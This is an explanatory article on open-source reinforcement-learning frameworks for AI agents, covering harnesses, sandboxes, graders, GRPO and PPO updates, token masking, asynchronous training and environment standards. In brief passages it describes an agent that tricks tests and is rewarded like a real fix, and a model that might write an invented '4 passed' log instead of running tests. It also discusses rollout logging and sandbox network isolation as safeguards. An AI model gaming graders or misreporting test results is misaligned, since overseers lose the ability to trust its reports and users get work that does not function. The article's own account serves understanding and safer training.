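# Open-source reinforcement-learning frameworks for AI agents: how they work, what they spread, and what their maintainers can do about safety

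## What these frameworks are and who maintains them

An open-source reinforcement-learning framework is shared software for training a language model by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the framework adjusts the model so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Developers first wrote such software to make chatbots answer in ways people prefer. They increasingly use it to train agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or clicking through websites. ByteDance, Alibaba, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have all released such frameworks, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run one.

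### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own only continues text, predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A second program, the harness, turns it into an agent. If the task is to fix a bug in a code repository (the files that make up a software project), the harness gives the model the bug report and a list of commands it may use. The model writes a command, such as a search for the function mentioned in the report. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and has the model continue. Dozens of turns later, the model has edited a file, run the project's tests and written that the work is finished.

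The harness usually sends those commands to a sandbox, an isolated machine or process, to keep them away from machines that hold anything valuable. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft Research's framework of that name, lists what one repair attempt can involve. The software creates a container, copies the repository into it, installs the packages the repository depends on, applies the model's edits, runs the tests, and then cleans up the container. At scale, thousands of these containers run at once.

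Researchers call the bug, the repository, the tools and the scoring together the environment. The grader, or verifier, gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. For a bug repair, it typically runs a set of tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. A rollout is one complete attempt, and a trajectory is the record of every command and output in that attempt, in order. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next action.

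A model can learn bug repair by imitation alone. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect trajectories from an expert, usually a stronger model, and train the policy to reproduce them token by token. Peng and colleagues gathered 107,000 trajectories from two larger models this way. But the policy sees only the situations the expert got into, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes and cannot discover a method the expert never used. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own attempts. It tries to fix the same bug several times, the grader scores each attempt, and the update makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever the better attempts had in common.

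Reinforcement learning brought a useful but modest gain for one of the Orchard models on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test built from real bug reports. The model solved 64.3% of the tasks after imitation and 67.5% after reinforcement learning on top. The team's browser agent is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning helps. It has 4 billion parameters, yet it far outperformed its 235-billion-parameter teacher model, which imitation alone does not normally achieve. However, this comparison covers both stages of training together.

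### What the framework supplies and what its user brings

rLLM, a framework from Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, shows the division of labour in a few lines of code. The user writes one function that runs the agent on a task and another that computes the reward. In the introductory example, the reward function compares the agent's answer with a stored one and returns 1.0 or 0.0; for bug repair the user would run the tests instead. rLLM places a gateway between agent and model. The gateway records each token together with the probability the model gave it, and the framework groups the trajectories, works out which did better than others and updates the weights. The agent's code stays the same whether the user is training the model or merely testing it.

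The developers of slime, the framework behind the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai, deliberately made the same choice. Their launch post, LMSYS's *slime* (2025), blames the proliferation of separate frameworks on "the trap of dictating how people should build their applications". In slime, an agent sends ordinary web requests to a single address, and users decide what happens between those requests.

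Framework maintainers have limited direct control over the safety of agent training, because the harness, the sandbox and the grader often sit outside the core code, in parts that the user picks or writes. Maintainers still influence these parts, mostly through the examples they publish. For instance, slime's repository includes a complete coding-agent example with sandboxed tools and test-based rewards, and a user in a hurry will start from that rather than write their own.

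Training agents also creates problems for software designed around single answers. OpenRLHF, one of the older frameworks, still uses single-turn training by default, which its developers say covers 99% of use cases, and offers multi-turn agents as an advanced mode. *LoongSage* (2026), a paper from Baidu, argues that many frameworks carry over assumptions from single-turn training. An agent's attempt at a task leaves changed files behind, needs a sandbox, and may take many times longer than the attempts running alongside it, leaving expensive processors idle. Baidu is promoting its own framework in the paper, but the developers of nearly every recent project advertise a solution to the same problems.

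### Open code, open weights and open environments

"Open source" can refer to training code, model weights, or environments and data. A developer can release any of these and keep the others private.

Someone who has the training code still needs a model to start from, tasks to train on and processors to run it all. Models trained with open code can themselves be closed. ByteDance used verl, the framework it started and published, to train a preview version of Doubao-1.5-pro, but it has not released the model's weights.

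A person who has only the weights can run the bug-repair agent on their own hardware, in any harness, and can keep running it if the developer later withdraws the model. However, they cannot see how the developer trained it or repeat the training. When DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 without the training code, other groups had to rebuild the method. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology rebuilt it on small models that month, using OpenRLHF.

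Someone who has only environments, such as a thousand broken repositories with tests, can use them to evaluate any model, including a closed one behind a paid interface. Training a model on them also requires its weights and a framework. By contrast, anyone with open weights and ordinary fine-tuning code can train a model to imitate recorded trajectories, without a sandbox, a grader or reinforcement learning. A maintainer who restricted only the reinforcement-learning code would not prevent this. Peng and colleagues released the sandbox service, the training recipes and the trajectories together, which is about as complete as such releases get.

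Computing power is scarce even when the code is open source, but small experiments need little of it. Prime Intellect, which also rents out processors, includes in its *PRIME-RL* repository a toy example that trains a 0.6-billion-parameter model to reverse text on one consumer graphics card in a few minutes. Teaching a slightly larger model to play Wordle takes two to four data-centre processors and a few hours. The same code can scale to more than 1,000 processors. Sandboxes cost extra. Peng and colleagues estimate that running 128 of them for ten days costs $7,078 with a commercial provider, and between $673 and $3,362 on a rented cluster running their own software.

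### The family of frameworks

The oldest project in wide use is TRL, from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly shared models. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), TRL's first code is more than six years old. OpenRLHF followed in August 2023 and verl in 2024. All three were developed around reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, grades the first model's outputs. Developers later found that for mathematics and code they could often check the answer directly instead of using a second model.

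Five new frameworks appeared between late February and early July 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 had shown how far such checks could take a model's reasoning. AReaL, from Ant Group and Tsinghua University, came out on 24 February. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the repository of NeMo RL, one of several training libraries from NVIDIA, to 16 March. SkyRL, which the Berkeley lab develops with the company Anyscale, followed on 6 May, Alibaba's *ROLL* on 30 May, and the slime launch post on 9 July.

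| Framework | Maintainer | Licence | First public | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Hugging Face | Apache 2.0 | 2020 | General library with more than 75 training methods; runs on a single processor |
| OpenRLHF | The OpenRLHF developers | Apache 2.0 | August 2023 | Training from feedback and checkable answers; agents as an advanced mode |
| verl | ByteDance's Seed team at first; the verl-project organisation since January 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 2024 | Large-scale training, up to 671 billion parameters |
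| AReaL | Ant Group and Tsinghua | Apache 2.0 | February 2025 | Reasoning models and agents, with attempts and updates running in parallel |
| NeMo RL | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | March 2025 | Training on one to more than 1,000 processors |
| SkyRL | Berkeley Sky Computing Lab and Anyscale | – | May 2025 | Long tool-using tasks, with a library of environments |
| ROLL | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | May 2025 | Reasoning, agents and Alibaba's shopping applications |
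| slime | Z.ai and Tsinghua | – | July 2025 | Training the GLM models |
| rLLM | Berkeley Sky Computing Lab | – | 2025 | Training existing agents without rewriting them |
| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | Apache 2.0 | 2025 | Large-scale agent training on environments from the company's public Environments Hub |
| Orchard | Peng and colleagues at Microsoft Research | – | 2026 | A sandbox service, with recipes for coding, browser and assistant agents |

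At least seven of the eleven frameworks use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the code for any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as they keep the notices. A maintainer who regrets a release can stop developing it but cannot recall copies that others already have.

The maintainers have different reasons for being involved. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai train their own models with the code they publish. NVIDIA sells the processors, Prime Intellect rents them out, and the Berkeley groups are academics with company sponsors. Control is also less concentrated than the names suggest. verl's maintainers list Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, Microsoft Research, NVIDIA, Amazon and several universities among its adopters and contributors, and some of these organizations compete directly with ByteDance. A proposal to change verl's defaults would have to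 suit many of them.

Usage is hard to measure. At the end of March 2026, Hugging Face compared several projects by stars, which are bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to a repository, and by monthly downloads from Python's public package index. verl had 20,200 stars to TRL's 17,800, but TRL had 3.0 million monthly downloads to verl's 101,600. OpenRLHF had 9,200 stars and only 3,600 downloads. prime-rl had 1,200 stars and no download figure, probably because its installer copies the code straight from GitHub. On the projects' own pages, slime has 7,800 stars, ROLL 3,300 and NeMo RL about 2,000. Downloads include automated reinstallations, and people can star a project out of curiosity without using it. Hugging Face also acknowledges that most deployments are private. These numbers are good enough to distinguish a large project from a small one, but they are a poor measure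 of how many people are training agents.

### How one project's defaults reach others

The eleven projects also depend on one another, so counting each one's users separately understates the reach of the larger ones. The closest dependency is a direct import, as with Unsloth and Axolotl, two fine-tuning tools with thousands of users between them, which run on top of TRL. Hugging Face says that renaming an argument or changing a default in TRL immediately became "someone else's incident". LLaMA-Factory, which has 69,000 stars, also relies on TRL for its reinforcement learning.

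Other projects build on existing frameworks. rLLM users can choose verl, the Tinker interface or the commercial platform Fireworks to handle weight updates by changing one setting. Alibaba's Dressage adds its own handling of agents and sandboxes to slime. Miles, from the company RadixArk, extends slime for business users. vime keeps slime's training side but replaces the program that generates the attempts.

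Some frameworks also copy code from one another. SkyRL's developers say they adopted code from verl and OpenRLHF, among others. MARTI, a system for training several agents together, is a fork of OpenRLHF, meaning a separate copy that its owners develop independently. LMSYS complains of the hours spent carrying bug fixes between forks, and of training runs that crash because someone missed a patch. Security fixes would also have to be copied between forks, which would slow their spread.

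Many of the frameworks rely on the same underlying software. Most generate attempts with vLLM or SGLang, two programs for running language models quickly, and many use NVIDIA's Megatron to spread training across processors. A problem in one of these programs can affect every framework that uses it. For example, verl's maintainers warn users to avoid an entire series of vLLM versions because its bugs can exhaust memory and cause unexpected errors.

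A safer default in TRL, verl or slime could reach many people who never chose it, but that reach also makes the default harder to introduce. Hugging Face now promises to keep TRL's core stable and puts new methods in an experimental area without that promise. Under the versioning convention it follows, changes that break existing users' code wait for a new major version. If a framework's maintainers cut sandboxes off from the internet by default, for example, some working training runs would fail after upgrading. Many users would not notice for months, because they stay on one exact version of the software. In verl's collection of training recipes, the maintainers ask that each recipe name the version it needs so that other people can reproduce the result.

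## How a training run turns attempts into new weights

These frameworks all repeat the same short cycle, called a training step, hundreds or thousands of times. In each step, the model attempts a batch of tasks, and the framework scores the attempts, updates the model's weights, and copies the new weights to the machines that will generate the next batch of attempts.

### One step, from task to new weights

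Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, describes a typical training step as 64 tasks with eight attempts at each. For the bug-repair agent, that means 512 attempts, each with its own copy of a repository.

The framework keeps two copies of the model, one in the generation program (usually vLLM or SGLang) and one in the trainer, which computes changes to the weights. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attempt travels between the two in Molt, a small NVIDIA framework that grew out of OpenRLHF. The agent's requests pass through a "capture server", which records tokens and their probabilities much as rLLM's gateway does. Once the grader returns a reward, the finished trajectory joins a queue. The trainer takes a batch from the queue, updates its copy of the model and sends the new weights to the generation program.

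Molt records tokens as the model generates them because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A framework that stored only the text and split it again later could adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the same problem by passing token numbers, rather than text, through every stage.

### How scores become an update

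The update depends on each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and this roughly doubles the memory that training needs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, drops the second network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

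$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts at the task, $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\operatorname{std}$ is the standard deviation and $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage.

Suppose the policy tries to fix one bug eight times and two of the attempts pass the tests. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If six attempts had passed, each success would get +0.58 and each failure −1.73, so attempts with the rarer outcome get the larger advantages, whether positive or negative. The formula uses only the scores, so an attempt that tricked the tests would get the same +1.73 as one that fixed the bug.

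When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This often happens on hard tasks. A policy that fixes a certain bug 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Zhang and colleagues discard such groups and keep generating until they have enough mixed ones. Alibaba's developers also select tasks in advance. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on the agent model ROME, describes cutting about 60,000 candidate tasks to roughly 2,000 of moderate difficulty. They estimated difficulty from how often several existing models solved each task.

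With the advantages in hand, the trainer adjusts the weights to increase an objective. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, give it in this form for PPO, and GRPO applies the same clipping to its own advantages:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\min\Big(u_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}\big(u_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_t\Big)\right],\qquad u_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

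- $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over tasks and attempts.
- $a_t$ is the $t$-th token the model wrote in the attempt, $H$ is the number of such tokens, and $s_t$ is everything the model had in front of it at that point, including the task and any tool output.
- $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model, with its weights as they now stand, gives to that token. $\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability under the model that wrote it. Their ratio is $u_t(\theta)$.
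- $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage. In GRPO it is the same for every token in an attempt.
- $\epsilon$ limits how far the ratio can usefully move. The clip function replaces any value outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of the range.

A common setting for $\epsilon$ is 0.2. With that setting, if the old model gave a token a probability of 0.10, raising that probability after a successful attempt improves the objective only up to 0.12, and lowering it after a failed attempt helps only down to 0.08. Clipping keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much at once. It does not limit the total change over a run, because the next step starts from the new probabilities and can change the same token's probability again.

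Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, usually the one training started from. Zhang and colleagues give this penalty a weight of only 0.0001, and Hu and colleagues leave it out of a long run with a tool-using agent. In runs like these, the objective does little to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

### Which tokens count

The model writes only a small part of a bug-repair trajectory. The rest is file contents, error messages and test logs. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a stretch of rollouts on SWE-bench tasks, the model wrote 3.3% of the tokens that passed through the processors and read the other 96.7%.

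Frameworks therefore mask the environment's tokens out of the loss, which is the quantity the trainer minimises (the objective with its sign reversed). Hu and colleagues write the masked loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the contribution of token $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the model generated the token and 0 if it did not. The sums run over the whole batch, so an attempt in which the model wrote 20,000 tokens has ten times as many terms as one in which it wrote 2,000.

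The mask excludes test logs from training because the policy chose to run the tests but did not choose what they printed. Without the mask, each successful attempt would train the model to write test logs, and the model might invent a line such as "4 passed" instead of running the tests. Each failed attempt would make accurate logs less likely. The ratio $u_t$ would also be meaningless for these tokens, because the generation program never sampled them. *LoongSage* describes giving each token of tool output a mask of zero, a placeholder probability and an invalid version number. The model still reads the output, and its later choices depend on it.

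When the text of an attempt grows too long, many harnesses replace the early turns with a summary, so the model continues from a text that no longer matches the recording. Molt's capture server compares each new request with what it has already recorded and opens a new segment if the two differ. All segments of an attempt share its reward. LoongSage does the same for the main agent but does not train on the work of helper agents it starts, because researchers have not settled how to divide credit among several agents.

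### Credit over many steps

GRPO gives a whole attempt one advantage. If a successful repair took 30 commands, all 30 get +1.73, including a pointless search and an edit that the model later undid. A sensible search in a failed attempt gets −0.58. Over many attempts these errors partly cancel, because a pointless command turns up in failures about as often as in successes. In longer attempts, more decisions share one score, so it takes more attempts for the useful decisions to stand out.

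The ROME team's alternative, Interaction-Perceptive Agentic Policy Optimization (IPA), divides an attempt into chunks. A chunk runs from one interaction with the environment to the next and usually ends in a tool call, so the 30-command repair has about 30 chunks. Each chunk gets its own share of the final reward:

$$G_k=\gamma^{\Delta}\,R_{\text{final}}$$

$R_{\text{final}}$ is the reward for the whole attempt, $\Delta$ is the number of chunks between chunk $k$ and the end, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. All the tokens in a chunk share the value $G_k$. This kind of discounting is routine in reinforcement learning, but it fails when applied to single tokens. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the first of 5,000 tokens would receive about 10⁻²² of the reward, while the first of 30 chunks would receive 75%.

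IPA also measures, chunk by chunk, how much the model has changed since it wrote the attempt. It takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, so one odd token has little effect. In a chunk of 100 tokens, if one ratio is 10 and the rest are 1, the mean is 1.02.

For tasks on which the model almost never succeeds, the framework also replays the opening of an expert's successful attempt and lets the model take over partway through. In the simplest version, the model first takes over near the end, when little is left to do, and then from earlier points as it improves. On one hard training task, the model failed every attempt under ordinary sampling but learned to solve the task from the beginning with this procedure.

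The evidence for IPA is thin. *Let It Flow* shows training curves on a small subset of the tasks, and the baseline is the team's own variant of REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. The curves favour the chunk-level method, but they do not show that it beats GRPO. According to the paper, a few decisive choices usually settle a long task, and some of them can come early, but a discount that counts back from the end gives early choices the least credit. Starting attempts at the decisive points partly makes up for this, since those attempts differ mainly in what the model does after that point.

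### Why frameworks generate and train at the same time

Producing attempts, or rollouts, takes up most of a training step. The ROME team cites earlier work that put the share at roughly 70%. It can be higher for agents. When Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, rollouts took 81.8% of the time, even though four times as many processors were generating rollouts as were training the model.

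Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, and an agent must also wait for each command to finish. Hugging Face estimates that 512 attempts of 32,000 tokens each, from a 32-billion-parameter model, would take 3.7 hours on one H100 data-centre processor and about 28 minutes on eight. Adding processors brings diminishing returns. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of generating processors by 50%, from 16 to 24, rollout time fell by only 10.3%. They estimate that even with unlimited processors, their rollouts would take 216 seconds a step, compared with 164 for training, because a single long attempt cannot be split across machines the way a batch of attempts can.

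In synchronous training, generation and updating alternate. The trainer cannot start until the slowest attempt has finished, and no new attempts are generated while the trainer runs. Hugging Face found that most of the libraries it surveyed address these delays with asynchronous training. One group of processors generates attempts continuously and places them in a buffer, while another trains on whatever the buffer holds.

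New weights now arrive while attempts are still under way. Copying them takes about 100 to 500 milliseconds with the most common method. Libraries differ in how they treat the unfinished attempts. ServiceNow's PipelineRL swaps the weights between tokens and continues, while SkyRL and slime interrupt the attempt and resume it from the text so far. Either way, several versions of the model can contribute to one attempt. LoongSage labels each token with the version that generated it, which would also let an incident investigator identify the weights that produced a particular command.

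### Staleness and how frameworks correct for it

An attempt's staleness is the number of weight updates between the model that produced it and the model now training on it. ROLL limits staleness with a setting called the asynchronous ratio, which is the largest allowed gap between the current version of the model and the version that started the attempt. With a ratio of 2, ROLL can train on an attempt that began under version 10 until the model reaches version 12. After that, ROLL discards it.

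AReaL controls the supply instead. It starts a new attempt only if

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_r-1}{B}\right\rfloor \le i+\eta$$

where $N_r$ is the number of attempts started so far, counting the new one, $B$ is the number the trainer uses in each step, $i$ is the current version and $\eta$ is the maximum staleness. The brackets mean rounding down. With $B$ = 512, $\eta$ = 4 and the model at version 10, AReaL can have started 7,680 attempts. The trainer has used 5,120 of those, so at most five batches are in progress or waiting. Fu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 4 for code and 8 for mathematics.

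Stale attempts contain mistakes that the current model may no longer make, and they lack the ones it has since picked up. The ratio $u_t$ also moves away from 1. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the current one gives it 0.20, the ratio starts at 2, already past the clipping limit of 1.2, so a success containing that token no longer raises its probability. Stale failures can do more damage. The ROME team warns that lowering the probability of large numbers of them can concentrate probability on useless tokens until the policy collapses.

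A framework that trains on whichever attempts finish first trains on too many short attempts and too few long ones. One of LoongSage's scheduling modes prevents this by holding back attempts that finish too far ahead of the oldest one still running. In Baidu's test, this mode was slightly faster than the mode without this restriction.

The simplest correction is to discard old attempts, which wastes the computing power used to produce them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the ageing that occurs while the model is still writing an attempt from the ageing that occurs while the finished attempt waits in the buffer. Its method, PACE, decides how many attempts to reject based on how full the buffer is, and which ones based on a measure of effective staleness. On mathematics tasks, PACE outperformed unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of its time savings.

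Frameworks can also keep old attempts and reweight them. AReaL's version changes the objective to

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\,\min\Big(u^{\text{prox}}_t\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}\big(u^{\text{prox}}_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon\big)\hat{A}_t\Big)\right],\qquad u^{\text{prox}}_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ is the probability under the model that wrote the token, and $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the probability under the model just before the present update. The same token now has a weight of 0.20/0.10 = 2, and clipping allows its probability to rise from 0.20 to 0.24. Because the limit is set relative to the recent model, old attempts no longer hold the policy near an outdated version. However, the weights make updates noisier, because a few tokens with very large weights can dominate an update. Most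 frameworks therefore cap the weights. ROME's training caps them at 1 and applies them only to failures, leaving successes at full strength.

According to Hugging Face's survey, NeMo RL discards attempts, SkyRL limits their supply, and verl and slime reweight them. prime-rl does all three. The survey lists ROLL under reweighting, but according to Alibaba's own description, it also discards attempts.

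Removing staleness would still leave a small error. The generation program and the trainer round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. The gap can widen in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, because a tiny difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through. Molt records each token's route during generation and repeats it in the trainer. When Hu and colleagues ran Molt on GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters, the average gap in log-probability stayed at or below about 0.0012, though the run lasted only 28 updates.

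Training on moderately stale attempts seems to do little harm when corrections are in place. Hu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, using attempts that were about eight updates old. The model's accuracy rose from 46.4% at the first evaluation to 66.4% after 1,450 updates, and training did not collapse. However, the agent made at most ten tool calls per problem, and repairing a bug can take several times as many.

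### How much time asynchronous training saves

The best-known figure is from 2025, when Fu and colleagues reported that AReaL trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems on the same number of processors. The model answered each mathematics or code problem in a single response. More recently, Hu and colleagues compared Molt's two modes by training a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on 16 processors. Asynchronous training finished 12,000 updates in 68.55 hours, 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training, which took 164.77 hours. Accuracy halfway through was nearly identical, at 48.80% and 48.91%.

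Figures for agents are scarcer. *Part II* (2025), the paper on ROLL's asynchronous version, ROLL Flash, reports a factor of 2.72 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, but only 1.81 on software engineering. It also finds that a small asynchronous ratio often gives nearly the full gain, which suggests that users rarely need to accept very old data. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu in which one setting moves a run from synchronous to fully asynchronous. All its modes reached the same reward level.

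| Framework | What the developers trained | Baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL (2025) | Mathematics and code models | Synchronous systems, same number of processors | Up to 2.77 |
| ROLL Flash (2025) | Agents for household tasks; agents for software engineering | The same training without asynchronous rollouts | 2.72; 1.81 |
| Molt (2026) | Mathematics model, 1.5 billion parameters | Its own synchronous mode, 16 processors | 2.40 |
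| Relax (2026) | Text model, 4 billion parameters; multimodal model, 30 billion | Generation and training taking turns on shared processors | 1.76; 2.00 |
| LoongSage (2026) | Mathematics model, 30 billion parameters | Generation and training taking turns on the same 16 processors | 1.35 |
| PEARL (2026) | Software-engineering agents, 8 and 30 billion parameters | ROLL with a fixed set of processors | 2.17 to 2.79 |

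These numbers can't be used to rank the systems because the baselines differ too much. PEARL could borrow up to 12 extra processors for rollouts, whereas the ROLL baseline had a fixed set. Against a rival system with the same changing supply of processors, PEARL's advantage was at most 36.3%. LoongSage's factor of 1.35 also shrinks against a stronger baseline. Baidu tested a version that still alternated between generating attempts and training but could set unfinished attempts aside and resume them later. This change alone gave a factor of 1.19, and full asynchrony was only about 14% faster than that. A good part of some headline gains probably comes from comparison with an untuned synchronous setup.

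### Rollouts inside the trainer or in a separate service

In many frameworks, the process that updates the weights also runs the agent loop, starting sandboxes, passing on tool calls and running the grader. Zhang and colleagues place SkyRL-Agent, rLLM and three other systems in this group, and they object that running agents and training them require different resources. Rollouts spend much of their time waiting for disks, networks and test suites, while training keeps processors busy with arithmetic. A team that switches trainers may also have to rebuild its agent code. The boundary of the group is not sharp, however. It includes Agent Lightning, which Hu and colleagues describe as separating the agent from training, and several people worked on both papers.

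ProRL Agent, an NVIDIA system by Zhang and colleagues, runs rollouts as a separate service. The trainer sends a task to a web address and gets back a finished trajectory with its reward. Each type of task has a handler with three functions that prepare the sandbox, run the agent and score the result. Separate groups of workers handle each stage, so a slow test suite does not prevent new sandboxes from starting. The trainer can also cancel attempts it no longer needs. Throughput fell from 0.37 to 0.30 tasks a second when the team turned cancellation off, and to 0.25 without the service's method of spreading work across model servers. These tests do not compare the service with the same rollouts run inside a trainer, so the case for separation rests more on convenience than on measured speed.

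The design also has a safety advantage, although Zhang and colleagues do not argue for it on those grounds. Every task enters and every trajectory leaves through one interface, whichever trainer is used, so an organisation could record all attempts there, decide who may submit tasks, and set network rules for the sandboxes. ProRL Agent already has an option that cuts a sandbox off from outside networks. ROCK, the sandbox manager that Alibaba uses with ROLL, goes further, with central logging and a proxy that applies separate outbound network rules to each sandbox. The same controls are possible when rollouts run inside the trainer, but each framework's maintainers have to build them into their own loop, and users who modify that loop can remove them by accident.

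Where the log is kept also affects which attempts it contains. A log kept on the trainer's side would miss many of them, because frameworks drop attempts that are too old, belong to groups with identical scores, or ended in errors before they reach the trainer. ROME's training also rejects attempts with repeated illegal tool calls, which are among those a safety reviewer would most want to read. A log kept by the rollout service could include all of these. Molt's capture server provides part of such a log, since it records everything the model reads and writes. It would not show what a command did inside the sandbox beyond the output it returned, so it would miss a network connection that printed nothing.

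Text logs take little storage. In one of Molt's throughput tests, the model generated about 880,000 tokens per step. Storing each token together with its probability in eight bytes would take about 7 megabytes a step, or 7 gigabytes over 1,000 steps. If tool output made the record 30 times larger, roughly the proportion in PEARL's measurement, the total would be about 210 gigabytes, which would cost little to store compared with the price of the processors. Screenshots take far more space. When Hu and colleagues trained an agent to operate a desktop computer, the images from a single update's 128 attempts were too large for one controlling process to hold in memory. A maintainer could reasonably log text by default and make images optional.

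## Environments and the public collections that share them

Every framework needs environments to run its rollouts in. Developers package and publish environments, so other groups can train on tasks they did not write.

### What a package contains

A package for the bug-repair task contains the bug report, a machine image, tools and a grader. The image is a stored file system with the repository and its dependencies installed, and each sandbox starts from a copy of it.

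Small changes to a task's instructions can make it much harder for an agent. The AI company Turing built Calendar Gym, in which an agent schedules meetings while seeing only part of other people's calendars. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave each calendar's identifier, but about 40% when the same task described the calendars in ordinary language.

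Meta and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv, a standard form for such packages, in October 2025 (announced in Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025)). According to OpenEnv's *Concepts*, a package contains a manifest with the name and version, a recipe for building the image, definitions of the actions an agent can take and the observations it gets back, and code for a server and a client.

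A package is only reproducible if it fixes exact versions. The example manifest in that guide identifies its image by the label "latest", which the image's owner can move to a new build at any time. Two people who follow the example a month apart may train on different builds. Identifying the image by a fingerprint of its contents would prevent this, but authors would have to update the manifest after every rebuild.

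### Reset, step and close

A trainer operates an OpenEnv environment through a few commands modelled on Gymnasium, a widely used reinforcement-learning library. In the project's Wordle example, "reset" starts a game with a hidden word. Each "step" submits a five-letter guess and returns which letters are correct, misplaced or absent, and the game ends after at most six guesses. For bug repair, "reset" would give the agent a clean copy of the repository, each "step" would run one command and return its output, and "close" would delete the sandbox. Every step also returns a reward and a flag for whether the task is over.

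The same package can serve an agent doing real work. According to OpenEnv's *Core API*, a server in production mode omits the web addresses for reset and step, which only a trainer needs. Training mode is the default, so whoever deploys the environment has to remember to switch to production mode.

Two environments can both have a step command and still be incompatible. NVIDIA's *Resources Server APIs*, part of the documentation for its environment library NeMo Gym, gives two examples. A step in Aviary takes a list of function calls, while a step in ToolSandbox can also take a sentence addressed to a simulated user, so each environment needs its own adapter.

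Environments also differ in when they give a reward. NeMo Gym has one protocol that scores every step and adds up the results, and another that scores the finished attempt once. A single final score suits bug repair, because a partial fix usually passes no more tests than the original code.

### What OpenEnv, verifiers and NeMo Gym make interchangeable

OpenEnv puts the whole task behind a server, so a trainer that can connect to one OpenEnv environment can connect to any of them. The grader is normally part of the environment. But in Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), the project's organisers called it "a protocol layer, not a reward framework" and announced plans to let users define rewards in other libraries. That would give users more freedom, but two groups could then train on the same environment with different graders, and a fix to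 one grader would not reach users of the other.

Prime Intellect's library verifiers divides the environment further. Version 1, which the company previewed in July 2026, has three parts:

- The taskset holds the tasks, their tools and their scoring.
- The harness can be a full coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, or the much simpler mini-SWE-agent.
- The runtime is the place where everything runs, such as a local process or a rented sandbox. It can start, stop, run a command, and read or write a file.

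Any taskset works with any compatible harness in any runtime. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* gives an example in which a user can put the same addition questions to a bare model or to a full coding agent. A researcher who sees odd behaviour in training can rerun the tasks under another harness to find out whether the behaviour comes from the model or the program around it.

Full coding agents call a model on their own schedule, so the verifiers library cannot control them one step at a time. It passes their requests through an "interception server", which records them much as rLLM's gateway does. The record stores each message once. The previous version stored the whole conversation again at every turn, so a conversation of 200 turns, each adding 1,000 tokens, would have required storing about 20 million tokens instead of 200,000.

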